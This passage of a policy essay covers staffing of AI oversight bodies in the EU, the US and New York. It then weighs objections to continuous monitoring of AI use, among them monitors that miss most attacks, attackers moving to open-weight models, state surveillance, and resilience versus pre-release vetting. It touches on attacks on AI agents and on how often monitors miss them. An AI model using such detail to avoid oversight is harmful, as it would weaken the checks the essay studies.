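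| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Registration and incident reports, from January 2027 |

The figures for the AI Office come from a parliamentary answer by the Commission's technology chief, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower number for the evaluation unit in July. Either way, there are about three people for each of the dozen or so frontier developers. The 30 or so evaluators needed to work inside those companies would take up roughly three quarters of the safety unit, leaving the rest to read incident reports and test models.

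Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the EU AI Office needs at least 200 staff for its safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office has also lost staff to its British counterpart. Another member, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. More staff wouldn't have changed that, because OpenAI made the connection only the day before announcing it publicly.

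The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that it has had no permanent leader for months and that its budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's. At $400,000 per person, $10 million pays for 25 people. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year, which would pay for 210 people and match the British institute's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

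A lack of staff can also make a legal power ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require the centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind companies only in proportion to the centre's capacity.

New York's DIGIT office hired its first full-time employee about 15 weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The attorney general has since set up a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This staffing may be enough at first, while there are few reports to read. Testing models and investigating incidents take far more people, so these tasks suffer most when an office is small.

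### False reassurance

Some people who oppose continuous monitoring altogether worry that officials will treat a lack of alerts as proof of safety. This has happened with monitors elsewhere. US hospitals used software from Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

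When a monitor misses most attacks, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that no attacks happened. If three attacks happened in a month and the monitor had a one-in-three chance of catching each, it would miss all three about 30% of the time.

But people also assume that all is well when nobody is monitoring. Services Australia had no alerts to reassure it about its Medicare portal in July 2026, yet it wasn't worried until OpenAI's search gave it a reason to be. An authority can reduce the danger of false reassurance by publishing, next to every incident count, the share of agent activity the count covers and the number of staged attacks the monitors missed. Authorities may be reluctant to do this because it would make the official figures look less impressive, so the law should probably require it.

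### Driving risky use elsewhere

If criminals know that developers monitor the use of closed models, they may switch to open-weight ones. Misuse would then fall in the authority's data while the real amount stayed the same. Some ordinary customers who value their privacy might leave too.

The evidence so far suggests that many attackers keep using closed models. The group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used Claude even though Anthropic had been publishing reports about the users it caught. Closed models are more capable than open-weight ones, and attackers don't need their own hardware to use them. Attackers who switch have to accept a weaker model, which helps their victims. As open-weight models catch up, attackers will have less reason to stay with closed models and will lose less by switching.

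The objection also doesn't apply to incidents in developers' own tests, such as the Hugging Face attack, which caused most of the alarm in 2026. A developer can't escape monitoring of its own new model by switching to someone else's.

### A tool for surveillance

A government that can search AI conversations for hackers can also search them for its critics. New technologies have led to wider state powers before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance. They also describe the US government's criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software.

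Users are best protected if the authority receives no conversations except those of particular suspects, under a warrant. For early warning it can mostly rely on counts, narrow queries and the logs of developers' own test agents. The companies hold the conversations whether or not an authority exists, so a law that set clear limits on access could leave users better protected than they are now.

However, the limits have to be set in law, because informal ones can disappear quickly. According to the Associated Press, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. Such an arrangement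 would be much more worrying for an authority that handled sensitive data than for one that only tests models.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences, of which making models safe is only one. They write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which in security includes patching flaws quickly, keeping backups that an attacker can't reach, and training people to respond. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that many approaches to AI risk focused on models' capabilities and how companies release them, and that society also had to get better at adapting.

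Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay argues that controlling who can get a dangerous model depends on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could break. Resilience spreads the defences across society, and they work whether the attacker uses a closed model, an open-weight one or none. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and these tools became a core part of the defence.

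They admit that this transition was rough. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time, and want AI-assisted security testing and rewards for finding flaws to reach those organisations too. That work is lagging in US critical infrastructure, where, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

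Resilience also has limits. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but it can't make stolen patient records secret again. Supporters of closer oversight want to stop some dangers earlier. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release, and points out that the United States already checks many products that affect health and safety. Sexton accepts that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, but argues that the capabilities for cyberattacks already exist.

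Vetting conflicts with the resilience view when it lets governments keep models, especially open-weight ones, from the public. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare, but they object to licensing systems that would let governments decide which models people can share.

Early warning fits both views. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that resilience requires government early-warning systems and getting information quickly to those who need it. A hospital can learn from monitoring which flaw to patch first, but the warning is useless if the hospital has no one able to patch it.

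The two also reinforce each other in the example of the customer-service agent, where an attack had reached 431 of 1,024 firms by the time the firms acted on day 35. If the authority's warning had come a week sooner, the attack would have reached 128. If the firms had instead been better defended, so that the number of victims doubled every eight days rather than every four, it would have reached about 21 by day 35. The authority would also have had another five weeks before the attack reached half the firms. Slowing the attack helps more than speeding up the warning in this example, but it would probably cost far more, because a thousand firms would have to improve their defences.

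Some of the money may come from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). That is 2,500 times CAISSI's annual budget. It could pay for a great deal of patching, but a government that relied on it would depend on OpenAI, a company it is supposed to watch, for its defences as well as its data.
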